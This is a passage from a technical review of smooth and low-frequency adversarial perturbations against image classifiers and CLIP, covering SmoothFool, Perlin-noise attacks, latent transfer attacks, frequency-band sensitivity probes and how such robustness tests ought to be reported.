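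*Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) criticises Guo et al. and Sharma et al. for limiting the norm in pixel space instead of frequency space. It argues that the resulting low-frequency patterns are easy to see even when the norm is small. Moving an ℓ2 limit to frequency space would change nothing, because the transform preserves the ℓ2 norm. Setting a separate limit for each frequency band could help, because it can allow less power in the bands that people see best.

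### Smoothing the search direction

Dabouei and colleagues smooth the direction of the attack instead. Take a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of f(x) = wᵀx + b. The shortest path to the boundary between the classes runs along the gradient w. SmoothFool blurs w with a low-pass filter g, then scales the result until it reaches the boundary:

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{w^\top \tilde w}\,\tilde w, \qquad \tilde w = g * w$$

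The tester chooses g, and the classifier determines the size of δ. The perturbation δ is ‖w‖‖w̃‖/(wᵀw̃) times as long as the shortest perturbation. If w has the flat spectrum of random noise and g is a Gaussian blur of σ pixels, this factor is about σ√π, which is 3.5 at σ = 2 and 18 at σ = 10.

A deep network has a curved decision boundary, so SmoothFool repeats the step until the network's answer changes. In each round, DeepFool finds a nearby image that the network classifies differently. SmoothFool takes the gradients of the two classes' scores at that image, uses their difference as w, and treats the boundary there as flat. It then calculates the smoothed step, corrects it so that all pixels stay in the valid range, and adds it to the current image.

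At σ = 2, the resulting perturbations were on average 1.1 to 2.3 times as large as DeepFool's on five ImageNet networks, and about eight times as large on two CIFAR-10 networks. Dabouei and colleagues summarise the increase as 1.8 times, which does not fit the CIFAR-10 results.

They also show that after i steps, the total perturbation's roughness Ω is at most i² times that of the roughest single step, so ten steps could make it up to a hundred times as rough. This bound does not cover normalised roughness. If the slowly varying parts of successive steps cancel, the total can be rougher relative to its size than any single step.

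### Penalties and weighted budgets

Another approach adds the roughness score Ω to the objective, so that the search trades smoothness against success. Suppose a perturbation costs ‖δ‖² + λΩ(δ) and the loss is linear. The best δ is then the gradient with each wave multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda(1-H)^2}$$

where H is the scoring filter's factor for that wave. At λ = 9, slow waves keep almost all their strength and the finest keep about a tenth. Raising λ weakens the fine waves further, but no finite λ removes them.

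Dabouei and colleagues start from a similar objective, ‖δ‖ + λΩ, and call SmoothFool's formula optimal for a linear classifier, but it is optimal for a different objective, which weights each wave's power by one over the blur's factor for that wave. For a Gaussian blur with σ = 2, the weight is 1.03 at 4 cycles across a 224-pixel image, 139 at 56 cycles and about 370 million at 112 cycles. SmoothFool therefore suppresses fine grain far more than a penalty of moderate strength does.

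The comparison attack penalises roughness (Ω) but not size. A uniform shift has no roughness, so it incurs no penalty. On ImageNet, this attack's perturbations were six to thirteen times as large as SmoothFool's and still much rougher, with a normalised roughness of 0.29 to 0.39.

A tester can also turn the weights into a budget:

$$\delta^\top M \delta \le \varepsilon^2$$

A robustness test can limit a perturbation's weighted power, using a matrix M that gives each spatial frequency its own weight. The allowed perturbations then form an ellipsoid. If the loss is linear with gradient w, the allowed perturbation that raises it most is proportional to M⁻¹w. When each frequency's weight is one over the factor by which a blur scales that frequency, multiplying by M⁻¹ applies the blur, so M⁻¹w is the blurred gradient used in SmoothFool.

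Kouni and colleagues proposed a budget of this form, with a more elaborate M. They describe δ by its match with many small patches of waves, called a Gabor frame, which cover a grid of positions and frequencies. There are more patches than pixels, so the patches overlap, and M gives less weight to patches that overlap heavily with the others. When a step leaves the ellipsoid, the nearest allowed perturbation is

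$$(I+2\lambda M)^{-1}\delta$$

with λ > 0 chosen to put the result on the surface. Their weights depend on overlap and not directly on frequency, so this is not a smoothness limit. The same formulas would work with weights that rise with frequency.

To compare their attack with others, Kouni and colleagues gave the ellipsoid the same volume as an ℓ∞ budget. Perturbations made for one standard ImageNet model fooled other models 74.5% of the time on average, against 33.6% for AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. But in 150,528 dimensions, equal volume does little to ensure that perturbations are similar in size. Stretching 2,352 axes tenfold and shrinking the rest by about 4% leaves the volume unchanged. The average ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes would better show how much of the advantage comes from larger perturbations.

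### Smoothing guided by the image

Zhang and colleagues let δ be rough where the image is rough. As in their smoothness score, each pair of pixels has a weight W_ij, which is large for neighbours of similar colour. Starting from an unrestricted array z, their smoothing operator finds the r that minimises

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,\|\hat r_i-\hat r_j\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|r-z\|^2$$

where r̂_i is r_i divided by the square root of pixel i's total weight. The first term makes similar neighbours change together, and the second keeps r close to z. The solution is

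$$r = (1-\alpha)\,(I-\alpha \mathcal W)^{-1} z$$

where 𝒲 is the matrix of weights, each divided by the square roots of the two pixels' totals. A final rescaling ensures that a uniform z stays uniform.

Zhang and colleagues used α = 0.997 for ImageNet. In a flat part of the image where each pixel has four equally weighted neighbours, this value spreads each entry of z over about nine pixels and halves the strength of stripes at about 5 cycles per 299-pixel image. The weights across a strong edge are close to zero, so the operator smooths each side separately and δ can jump at the edge.

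The attack searches over z and adds the smoothed result to the image. The operator smooths across the whole image at once. A simple penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels would also work, but its effect would spread only a short distance per iteration, and each iteration needs a pass through the classifier. The smoothed attack is slow, taking 205 seconds per image on ImageNet, compared with 47 for the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack.

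Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images. Against the classifier InceptionV3, both attacks succeeded 99% of the time, and smoothing reduced the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation from 4.91 to 3.00. On 93% of the images, the smoothed version scored better on "most apparent distortion", the visibility measure that had agreed best with human judgements in an earlier comparison.

They conclude that smoothness did not require larger perturbations. However, a constraint that only rules out perturbations cannot make the smallest successful one smaller, so the reduction in size with smoothing shows that the ordinary attack had stopped far from the smallest one. Projected gradient descent without smoothing needed an average size of only 1.80.

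Smoothing the gradient at each step of projected gradient descent raised the average perturbation size to 2.10 and lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 96%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average size nearly doubled, from 1.71 to 3.36. Those images are mostly flat black and white, so the smoothed gradient had little in common with the original and did little to change the model's prediction.

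Smoothing had mixed effects on attacks against defended models. It lowered the Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate from 95% to 75% against an adversarially trained InceptionV3, but raised it from 93% to 99% on MNIST. In another test, a filter cleaned images before classification without the attacker's knowledge. The smoothed attack succeeded 67% of the time and the ordinary one 50% when the perturbation's ℓ2 norm was limited to 5, but the ordinary attack did better with no limit.

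The smoothing that Zhang and colleagues call a hard constraint does not, as written, exclude any perturbation. The matrix I − α𝒲 is invertible, so every perturbation r, however rough, has a z that produces it, and the objective does not penalise a large z. The smoothness must therefore come from starting at z = 0 and stopping after a limited number of steps. With enough steps, the search could in principle reach the same rough perturbations as the ordinary attack.

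### Patterns with a few parameters

A tester can also choose a family of patterns and search only its parameters. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, used Perlin noise, which film-makers use to generate natural-looking textures. It places random slopes at the points of a square grid and interpolates smoothly between them. Co and colleagues add up to four such layers, each with half the grid spacing of the last, and pass the sum S through a sine:

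$$\delta(x,y) \propto \sin\big(2\pi\varphi\, S(x,y)\big)$$

The search has four parameters: the horizontal and vertical grid spacings, the number of layers, and φ. It produces a single pattern that can be added to many images.

Perlin noise is smooth if the grid is coarse, but applying the sine can make it rough. With one layer and a grid spacing of λ pixels in both directions, the stripes near a grid point have φ/λ cycles per pixel. On a 224-pixel image with λ = 56, this is 4 cycles per image when φ = 1 and 112 when φ = 28, which is the maximum for an image of that width. Co and colleagues allow φ up to the width of the image. They explain that their term "high-frequency" refers to closely spaced edges, which is different from spatial frequency.

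Brunner, Diehl and colleagues used Perlin noise, without the sine, to guide a search. Their *Guessing Smart* (2018) modifies the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image the model already assigns to the wrong class and moves it towards the original. Random steps along the way help the image stay in that class. They draw these steps from Perlin noise, so most are smooth.

The final δ need not be smooth. It starts as the difference between two photographs, including all their edges, and the attack shrinks this difference without filtering it. In one variant, Brunner and colleagues also multiply each step by the pixel-by-pixel difference between the images, so the step contains those edges too. Guo and colleagues' low-frequency version of the Boundary Attack starts from random noise, so its final δ may not be smooth either.

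### Changing the image's own waves

Kim, Kim and Lee, in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, change the waves already in the image. For each wave, they search for a factor that scales its strength or a phase shift that moves its stripes. Both waves in a matching pair must change together so that the pixel values stay real numbers.

Multiplying a wave by a factor m produces a perturbation |m − 1| times as strong as the wave. Shifting its phase by θ produces one 2|sin(θ/2)| times as strong, so a 60° shift produces a perturbation as strong as the wave itself, and no phase shift can produce one more than twice as strong. Natural images have most of their power at low frequencies, so equal phase shifts at all frequencies give a mostly smooth δ. But the search can still concentrate on the fine waves unless the tester excludes them.

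Kim and colleagues minimise a weighted squared difference between the images, minus the classification loss. They report the size of the change as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is the ℓ2 size in other units and doesn't measure smoothness. For a colour image 224 pixels square, 40 decibels means an ℓ2 size of 3.9.

A phase shift doesn't change a grey image's power spectrum unless pixel values are later clipped, so Corbino's detector would miss most phase shifts.

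### Clipping

All these methods also have to respect limits on individual pixels, and enforcing those limits can reintroduce high frequencies. Suppose a test allows no frequency above 8 cycles per image and no pixel change above 8/255, and the search produces vertical stripes at 4 cycles with a peak of 16/255. Clipping every pixel to the limit flattens the peaks and troughs. About 95% of the remaining power stays at 4 cycles, but nearly 5% appears at 12 cycles and small amounts at 20, 28 and above, so the clipped wave breaks the frequency limit. It is still very smooth, although its normalised roughness at σ = 1 rises from 0.00004 to about 0.0004.

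Filtering out frequencies above 8 cycles fixes that, but the resulting wave peaks at 9.7/255, which exceeds the pixel limit. The order in which the limits are enforced matters because only the last one is sure to hold.

Alternating between clipping and sharp filtering makes δ converge to a perturbation that meets both the pixel limits and the frequency limit. The perturbations within each type of limit form a convex set, which is a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Clipping moves δ to the nearest point in the pixel set, and sharp filtering moves it to the nearest point in the frequency set. Neither step moves δ further from any perturbation that is in both sets. At least one such perturbation always exists, since δ = 0 is in both.

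Convergence can be slow. In the example, the peak after each filtering is 9.7, 8.9, 8.6 and 8.4, in units of 1/255, and it approaches 8. The result also may not be the closest perturbation to the starting one that meets both limits. Dykstra's algorithm finds the closest one by carrying a correction from each round to the next.

A simpler final step is to scale the whole perturbation by 8/8.4, which meets the pixel limit and adds no new frequencies. Scaling can fail to keep the image in its valid range, however, if some pixels are already at their minimum or maximum value. For example, if δ would brighten a white pixel, only a scale factor of zero keeps that pixel valid.

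Clipping to the valid range can also make a perturbation less smooth than clipping to a fixed ℓ∞ limit would. For example, suppose a constant perturbation brightens an image of black text on a white page. The ink can become lighter but the paper cannot, so after clipping, δ is positive on the ink and zero on the paper, with sharp edges along the outlines of the letters.

Dabouei and colleagues designed SmoothClip for this problem. It marks every pixel above the valid range, blurs the marks with the same filter g, multiplies them by the largest overshoot and a step size, and subtracts the result from δ. It uses a separate map for pixels below the range. Each correction is smooth because it is a blurred map. The algorithm repeats these steps until all pixels are valid.

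SmoothClip's published loop can need many rounds. Each round removes only a fraction of the largest overshoot, so the overshoot never reaches exactly zero, and the loop stops only because of rounding or a tolerance. For a single invalid pixel, with a Gaussian blur of σ = 10 and the step size of 0.1 used for ImageNet, halving the overshoot takes more than 4,000 rounds. The overshoot shrinks much faster when the invalid area is large. The convergence result for alternating projections does not apply to SmoothClip, because SmoothClip does not look for the nearest valid perturbation.

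Two other operations can add high frequencies. Many ℓ∞ attacks use only the sign of the gradient at each step, which turns a slow wave into a square wave with 19% of its power at higher frequencies. Masking the gradient before taking the sign does not prevent this. Saving the image with 8 bits per channel rounds every value to a multiple of 1/255. For a slow wave with a peak of 8/255, the rounding error has about 0.3% of the wave's power and spreads over many frequencies.

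### Claims and reporting

A hard frequency cutoff supports the clearest claim, if the final δ still meets it. The tester defines the set of allowed perturbations before the test, and the set is the same for every image apart from the valid pixel range. If the search fails, the tester can say that this attack found no harmful perturbation within ε and below, for example, 13.5 cycles per image. Someone else can then run a stronger attack on the same set to look for one that the first attack missed. A weighted budget supports the same kind of claim, but it permits small amounts of fine detail.

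A roughness penalty does not define such a set. The same λ can give a smooth perturbation for one image and a rough one for another, depending on how steeply the loss rises. If the attack succeeds, the tester can report the size and roughness of the perturbations found. If it fails, it is unclear which perturbations the model has withstood, since an attack with a smaller λ might have found a successful one that was nearly as smooth. SmoothFool uses a fixed filter but no size limit, so the natural result to report is the size of the smooth perturbation needed to fool the model on each image.

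Image-guided smoothing is better suited to claims about visibility. It adapts the perturbations to each image, and testers can use a measure such as most apparent distortion to check whether people are likely to notice them. But a textured image permits much rougher perturbations than a flat one, so testers can learn little from the results about any particular frequency band. A tester could define a fixed rule by limiting the weighted sum of differences between neighbouring pixels, but the set of allowed perturbations would still vary with the image.

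To make any of these tests repeatable, a report has to give the transform, the cutoff with its unit, and the image size. "Low-frequency" alone is too vague, because it can describe very different cutoffs. At r = 1/8 on 224-pixel images, Guo and colleagues keep waves up to 13.5 cycles per image along each side, while Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency mask with n = 128 on 299-pixel images keeps waves up to 63.5. The shape of the cutoff also matters, because a square block of coefficients includes diagonal waves with up to √2 times the frequency of the highest horizontal and vertical ones. For a blur, the report has to give σ, the kernel width, and the treatment of edges.

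The report should also explain how the test handles colour. If each channel has independent random coefficients, on average two thirds of the power goes into differences between the channels, so most of the perturbation changes colour. Using the same pattern for all three channels changes only their common level and reduces the 2,352 numbers to 784.

A test report should include the norm, ε and pixel scale of the size limit, and the order of masking, taking signs, clipping and rounding. If the test alternates between limits, the report should also include the number of rounds.

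Finally, the report should include the measured spectrum of δ, where δ is the saved image minus the original. The spectrum shows how much power has leaked past the cutoff. A smoothness score such as that of Duhme and colleagues, divided by the size of δ, is a useful addition.

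## What attacks limited to low frequencies have found

Published results seem to disagree about how dangerous low-frequency perturbations are. Dabouei and colleagues (2019) attacked a classifier trained on adversarial perturbations. Their smooth perturbations changed its prediction on 72.8% of images, compared with 12.3% for DeepFool, an ordinary attack. But Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, found that low-frequency perturbations of CLIP's input images had to be about eight times as large as high-frequency ones to do the same damage.

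These results are compatible because the test conditions differed. In the 2019 comparison, the smooth perturbations were much larger than DeepFool's, and both attacks computed their perturbations on an undefended model other than the one tested. The attacks on CLIP had a fixed perturbation budget and full access to the undefended model they targeted.

### Random noise and gradient search

In 2018, Guo and colleagues added random noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often the classifier ResNet-50 changed its answer. At equal ℓ2 size, low-frequency noise changed the answer far more often than unrestricted noise. It did so most often when limited to waves of up to about 13.5 cycles per image (r = 1/8).

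The ranking reversed when the attack could use the gradient. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every image both without a restriction and at r = 1/8, but the perturbations at r = 1/8 were 1.6 times as large in ℓ2 norm. The attack succeeded on 95.5% of images at r = 1/16 and on 56.0% at r = 1/32, which left only 147 numbers to search.

Both rankings can follow from the same gradient. Suppose, as before, that a linear classifier has 40% of its gradient's squared size in the lowest 1/64 of the coefficients. For a given ℓ2 size, the best low-frequency perturbation has 63% (√0.4) of the effect of the best unrestricted one. But random low-frequency noise typically has about five times (√(0.4 × 64)) the effect of random unrestricted noise, because most of the unrestricted noise's power is in higher-frequency components that each have little effect.

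Low frequencies are useful to attackers who can only query a model and have to try random steps. Guo and colleagues report that restricting the search to low frequencies cut the median number of queries for the Boundary Attack by a factor of four, to about 1,000. It halved the number for another attack, which estimates the gradient from random samples. Needing fewer queries does not imply that the smallest harmful perturbation is smooth.

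### Defended and undefended ImageNet classifiers

In 2019, Sharma and colleagues compared masks from different parts of the frequency spectrum. The low-frequency masks always worked better than the others, so the smaller search space was not the reason for the low-frequency masks' success.

The high-frequency mask in the paper's main text keeps more components than the low-frequency mask when n is 128 or less. The appendix gives a version of the high-frequency mask that keeps as many components as the low-frequency one. The conclusion holds under either definition.

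Low-frequency attacks did better than unrestricted ones only against models with a defence. The low-frequency attack did worse than the unrestricted one on NASNet, which had no defence. Against an adversarially trained classifier, it did better with a single step and in ten-step targeted attacks, where the goal is one particular wrong answer. When any wrong answer was allowed, the unrestricted attack did about as well with ten steps.

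A perfect search would never do worse with more perturbations to choose from. The unrestricted attack could have used every low-frequency perturbation, except those with peaks that masking pushed over the limit. Where it did worse with full access to the model, it had failed to find perturbations that were available to it. Low-frequency attacks are therefore a useful check when a model appears highly robust to an unrestricted attack.

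Low-frequency perturbations had a larger advantage against defences that had not been used in making them. Sharma and colleagues tested four leading entries from a 2017 competition, each of which cleaned or transformed the image before classification. They made perturbations for the adversarially trained classifier alone, then tested them with each entry's preprocessing in place. The winning entry's trained denoiser gave no extra protection against low-frequency perturbations. Overall, the defended models were about as vulnerable to these perturbations as the undefended one.

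On CIFAR-10, restricting the attack to low frequencies weakened it. With full access to an adversarially trained model and a budget of 8/255, the unrestricted attack had a success rate of 54.6%. Keeping only the lowest 16 × 16 frequency components lowered the rate to 46.4%, and keeping only the lowest 4 × 4 lowered it to 26.5%.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to image size, since a 32-pixel image has few frequencies to choose from. But the models were also trained differently, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. The ImageNet model was trained on one-step perturbations, some of them made for other models. The CIFAR-10 model was trained on perturbations from a multi-step search, which had the same budget as the test and could find smooth perturbations whenever they were the most harmful.

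### The size of SmoothFool's perturbations

Dabouei and colleagues also used CIFAR-10, but their results seem to show the opposite. They applied SmoothFool with three widths of blur, σ, to a ResNet-18 classifier under several defences. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that each attack changed.

| Defence | DeepFool | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on one-step perturbations | 15.6 | 58.6 | 70.7 | 78.0 |
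| Training on projected gradient descent | 12.3 | 57.2 | 67.3 | 72.8 |
| Training on SmoothFool, σ = 1 | 37.2 | 11.5 | 42.9 | 53.4 |
| Trained denoiser | 11.2 | 43.7 | 57.2 | 66.2 |
| MagNet, which maps images back towards natural ones | 8.9 | 46.4 | 65.5 | 52.6 |

Dabouei and colleagues conclude that smoothness helps perturbations get past defences, but the perturbations they compare differ in size as well as smoothness. On the undefended ResNet-18, SmoothFool's perturbations at σ = 2 had an average ℓ2 size of 1.60, about eight times that of DeepFool's. For comparison, the largest ℓ2 size possible for these images under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is 1.74. Dabouei and colleagues also show that the perturbations grow as σ increases on ImageNet.

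The attacks were generated without information about the defences, which puts DeepFool at a particular disadvantage. Its perturbations only just cross the undefended model's decision boundary, so even a small shift in the boundary can make them fail.

In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Sharma and colleagues made perturbations for an undefended model, with a fixed budget of 8/255, and tested them on a model defended by training with projected gradient descent. The success rate was 14.4% when the perturbations could use all frequencies and 14.0% when they could use only the lowest 4 × 4 components. The defended model's ordinary error rate was 12.9%, so neither attack had much effect if the success rate includes images the model already got wrong.

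The two studies used similar degrees of smoothness. A blur of σ = 5 halves the strength of waves at 1.2 cycles per 32-pixel image, and the 4 × 4 mask removes frequencies above 1.5 cycles. The networks differed, but the size of the perturbations is the most likely explanation for most of the gap between 12.3% and 72.8%.

SmoothFool shows that very smooth perturbations can change a network's answers when their size is unlimited. On the undefended ImageNet networks, it succeeded on every image with blurs up to about σ = 19, and on at least 20% of images at σ = 165. On CIFAR-10, a blur of σ = 100 reduces the perturbation to little more than a constant colour shift. With that blur, SmoothFool fooled the network VGG-F on 52.1% of birds but only 6.5% of cars. Cars come in many colours, so the network may rely less on colour to recognise them.

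### CLIP

Nie and colleagues measured how far perturbations in different frequency bands could move CLIP's image features. They used projected gradient descent to lower the cosine similarity between the features of the original and perturbed images, with a mask that confined the perturbation to one band. Perturbations in the lowest band, from 0 to 30 (apparently in cycles per image), moved the features little, especially at budgets below 4/255. Perturbations in the middle and upper bands moved them much further.

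In a related comparison, a low-frequency attack needed a perturbation size of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255. At 16/255, the low-frequency attack left conspicuous waves in the image.

The band experiment's formula applies the ℓ∞ limit before the mask, so the perturbation that CLIP receives may be smaller or larger than the stated budget. This probably has little effect on the result. If the values of a band-limited gradient are normally distributed, taking their signs keeps at least 2/π, or 64%, of the power inside the band. Masking then leaves at least 80% of the ℓ2 size in any band.

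The number of waves in each band could matter more. On a 224-pixel image, a circle of radius 30 cycles contains about 2,800 waves, while the ring from 60 to 90 cycles contains about 14,100. If the gradient were equally strong at every wave, an attack in the ring would be √5, or about 2.2, times as effective as one in the circle. That would explain a substantial part of an eightfold difference, but leave a factor of more than three unexplained.

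The ratio may also depend on how much damage the attacks have to match. An unrestricted attack at 1/255 cut CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.9% to zero, so 2/255 is more than an attacker needs. Guo and colleagues instead compared the smallest perturbations that changed ResNet-50's answer and found a ratio of 1.6. The two ratios measure different things on different models, but the low-frequency attack was less efficient in both cases. The result for NASNet also suggests that low-frequency attacks are less efficient.

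Filtering the image gives further evidence that unrestricted attacks on CLIP depend on fine detail. At a budget of 1/255, an attack reduced average accuracy over 16 datasets from 63.6% to 1.0%. Removing high frequencies from the attacked images raised accuracy to 34.5%, although the same filter lowered accuracy on clean images to 56.7%.

Nie and colleagues built a more elaborate defence on this effect. It compares CLIP's features for an image and a blurred copy. If their cosine similarity is below 0.85, it treats the image as attacked and adjusts it. This raised average accuracy under attack to 58.1%. A smooth perturbation would mostly survive the blur, so the comparison might miss it. Testing the defence against low-frequency attacks at 16/255 would show whether it does.

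The main results also include versions of CLIP trained on adversarial perturbations, but the attacks on them could use any frequency. These models appear extremely robust. The encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues trained for stable features scored 66.6% on clean images from six general datasets and 65.4% under a strong attack at 4/255.

These attacks probably did not target the fine-tuned models themselves. One such model scored 5.2% on clean photographs of aircraft and 7.9% on attacked ones, and an attack on the model itself should not raise its accuracy. In Schlarmann and colleagues' own tests with LLaVA, an attack at only 2/255 more than halved the average score. Nie and colleagues most likely made the perturbations for the original CLIP and reused them. If so, the scores are weak evidence of how well the fine-tuned models resist an attacker with full access, at any frequency.

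### Transfer between models

Smooth perturbations could transfer better between models even when they are no more effective with full access to the model, because fine patterns may exploit details of one particular model. On undefended models, Sharma and colleagues found no benefit from restricting perturbations to low frequencies, while Dabouei and colleagues found a modest one. In the second study, perturbations made for VGG16 fooled ResNet-101 on 12.6% of images without smoothing and on 20.7% with smoothing at σ = 10.

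Dabouei and colleagues scaled every perturbation to the same peak, 16/255, but this does not make their ℓ2 sizes equal. Unfiltered noise has rarer and more extreme peaks than blurred noise, so at the same peak the blurred noise has a larger ℓ2 size, by about 30% at σ = 10 if both are normally distributed. The baseline is also weak, because scaling up a minimal perturbation after the search is a poor way to make it transfer. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, used an attack designed for transfer and let it search with the full budget.

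*Latent Transfer Attack* (LTA) reports much higher success. The attack uses the part of the image generator Stable Diffusion that compresses an image into a short code and decodes it. It searches for a change to the code that makes the decoded image fool a classifier. During the search, it randomly resizes and crops the image so that the perturbation does not depend on one exact alignment. The perturbations have most of their power at low frequencies.

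LTA perturbations made for ResNet-50 fooled nine classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself, 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 83.4% for the best competing attack. The gap was wider on the four transformers among them, at 86.5% against 72.8%. LTA also had the highest success rate against each of the five defences tested. One of these was an adversarially trained model, which LTA fooled 57.6% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the best competing attack.

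The paper attributes this to the low-frequency bias, but the perturbations are also very large. LTA enforces its nominal limit of 16/255 only through a penalty. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio was 22.26 decibels, or a root-mean-square change of about 20/255. Any perturbation within the limit would have a ratio of at least 24.05 decibels. Compressing and decoding the image without any attack changed it by about 13/255.

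In a version without the random resizing or the penalty, additional smoothing of the code cut average transfer success from 96.8% to 82.0%. It also reduced the root-mean-square change from about 26/255 to 18/255, so the drop in success may come from the smaller change. Comparing smooth and rough perturbations of equal ℓ2 size, with the same random resizing, would test the paper's explanation directly.

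LTA's images were also easy to spot. Eight participants judged whether single images were original or modified. They judged 91.5% of clean images to be original, but only 19.0% of LTA's. The figures for two pixel-based attacks were 19.2% and 11.5%. DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model, reached 57.0%, but its average transfer success from ResNet-50 was only 51.1%. With so few participants, the small differences between attacks mean little.

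### Training against both fine and smooth changes

Adversarial training on one kind of perturbation can leave a model vulnerable to another. Dabouei and colleagues trained a classifier on SmoothFool perturbations at σ = 1. New perturbations of that kind fooled it on only 11.5% of images, but DeepFool fooled it on 37.2%, three times DeepFool's rate against the classifier trained with projected gradient descent. Size cannot explain DeepFool's higher success rate, because its perturbations are smaller than SmoothFool's.

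Training on smooth perturbations also helped against colour changes. An attack that randomly shifts an image's hue and saturation fooled the classifier trained on SmoothFool 21.0% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the one trained with projected gradient descent.

The obvious remedy is to train on both kinds of change. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, argue that the two goals conflict. To classify an image, a model needs its loss to respond to some informative direction u in the space of images. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and suppose that its inner product with u has to be at least C. Let V be the set of directions that correspond to small colour changes. Under the ℓ2 norm, the smallest possible gradients are

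$$\min \|g\|_2 = \frac{C}{\|u\|_2}, \qquad \min_{g \perp V} \|g\|_2 = \frac{C}{\operatorname{dist}(u,V)}$$

In the second formula, small colour changes must not affect the loss at all. If part of u lies in V, the distance from u to V is less than the length of u, so the gradient has to be larger. A larger gradient makes the model more sensitive to pixel noise.

The gradient grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − s), where s is the share of the squared length of the informative direction u that lies among the colour changes V. The increase is 5% for s = 0.1, and the gradient doubles for s = 0.75. The theorem proves that the gradient grows but does not estimate s, so it cannot show that the conflict is serious in practice.

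Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-34 classifiers on CIFAR-100 with several existing methods for combining attacks, and found that accuracy varied widely between attacks. With one method, RAMP, accuracy was 25.5% under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 but 2.9% under a colour attack called ACE. With another, MNG, it was 4.7% under the ℓ∞ attack and 30.3% under ACE.

These imbalances depend partly on the dataset and network. On CIFAR-10 with the same network, RAMP scored only 3.3% against pixel noise but 38.4% against ACE, the reverse of its CIFAR-100 pattern. The colour attacks also have no explicit size limit, so the scores do not show which kind of change is more harmful at equal size.

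Xie and colleagues' own method, TaFD, estimates what kind of attack an image contains and sends the image through filters trained for that kind. With ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, it scored 13.6% against the ℓ∞ attack and 37.4% against ACE. With MobileViT, a network that combines convolutions and a transformer, it scored 22.4% against ℓ∞ and 21.6% against ACE. RAMP (21.3% and 3.2%) and MNG (19.1% and 13.9%) scored lower on both attacks, so at least with that network, neither had reached the best available compromise.

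An attacker can also target the choice of filters. Xie and colleagues tested an attack designed to cause both the wrong choice of filters and the wrong answer. It often caused the wrong choice, but it was no better at causing wrong answers than an attack aimed only at wrong answers. This is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker could always drop the extra goal. A search for wrong choices that lead to wrong answers might do better.

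All these training experiments used 32-pixel images, including Tiny-ImageNet pictures that Xie and colleagues shrank to that size. Sharma and colleagues' results differed between 32-pixel and 299-pixel images, so the balance between fine and smooth changes could also differ for models that take larger images.

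## Measuring a model's sensitivity frequency band by band

A low-frequency attack shows whether a search for adversarial perturbations succeeded in one part of the spectrum. Other probes compare a model's responses across many frequencies. Some add a pattern of known frequency to the image, some remove or scramble the information in a band, and some analyse the model's gradient or the perturbations that attacks produce. Papers often call the result "sensitivity" or "reliance" whichever probe they use, but different probes can give different results for the same model.

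### One wave at a time

Yin and colleagues add a single wave to every test image and record the error rate. For each frequency (i, j), they take a wave U with an ℓ2 size of 1 and compute

$$\tilde X_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

where v sets the size and r is +1 or −1 at random, chosen separately for each colour channel. Doing this for every frequency gives a grid of error rates called a Fourier heat map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre. A second version records how far the output of one of the network's layers moves, so it measures tolerance by features instead of by answers.

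An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with added Gaussian noise both greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. Noise training had a similar effect on an ImageNet classifier.

These waves are fairly large, with a size v of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 on ImageNet. If v applies to each channel separately, as the formula implies, the waves peak at about 45/255 on CIFAR-10 and 25/255 on ImageNet.

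Heat maps also take a lot of computation for large images. The main ImageNet map covers only frequencies up to 31 cycles per image along each side. Testing these 1,985 different waves on 50,000 images each takes about 99 million classifications. A second map covers the full spectrum at v = 40, but the error rate is at least 95% in a large area around the centre, so it is hard to tell which frequencies in that area matter most.

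A low error rate on the map means that a wave chosen without a search did little harm, but an attack could still find a harmful combination of waves in the same band. The map also tests few positions of the stripes, since flipping the sign moves them by only half a cycle.

### The spectrum of the gradient

The gradient gives similar information at much lower cost. As with the cosine transform, transforming the pixel gradient gives the slope of the loss along each wave. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, average the gradient over the three colour channels, transform it into G(u, v), and add up its power in rings of equal frequency:

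$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|G(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1}|G(u,v)|^2}$$

Here r(u, v) is the wave's distance from zero frequency, rounded to a whole number of cycles. The average of P_k over 1,000 images is the model's "Fourier sensitivity".

The sensitivity profile varied with the dataset, the architecture and the training method. Ordinary ImageNet models were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. CIFAR-10 models were most sensitive to high frequencies, while models trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, were most sensitive to low frequencies. Adversarial training moved the peak to low frequencies on all three datasets. Results from tests with added waves broadly matched the profiles on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

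Three steps in the calculation affect what a profile means:

- Adding up whole rings favours higher frequencies, because larger rings contain more waves. On a 224-pixel image, the ring at 112 cycles has about twice as many as the ring at 56. A gradient of equal strength at every wave would give a profile that rises up to 112 cycles.
- Averaging the colour channels cancels a gradient that is positive in red and equally negative in green. The profile therefore misses sensitivity to some colour patterns.
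- Dividing by the total power removes the gradient's length. Two models can have the same profile even if one has a gradient a hundred times as steep.

The gradient also describes only very small changes to the input. The slope of the loss can vary over larger ones, such as the waves in the heat maps.

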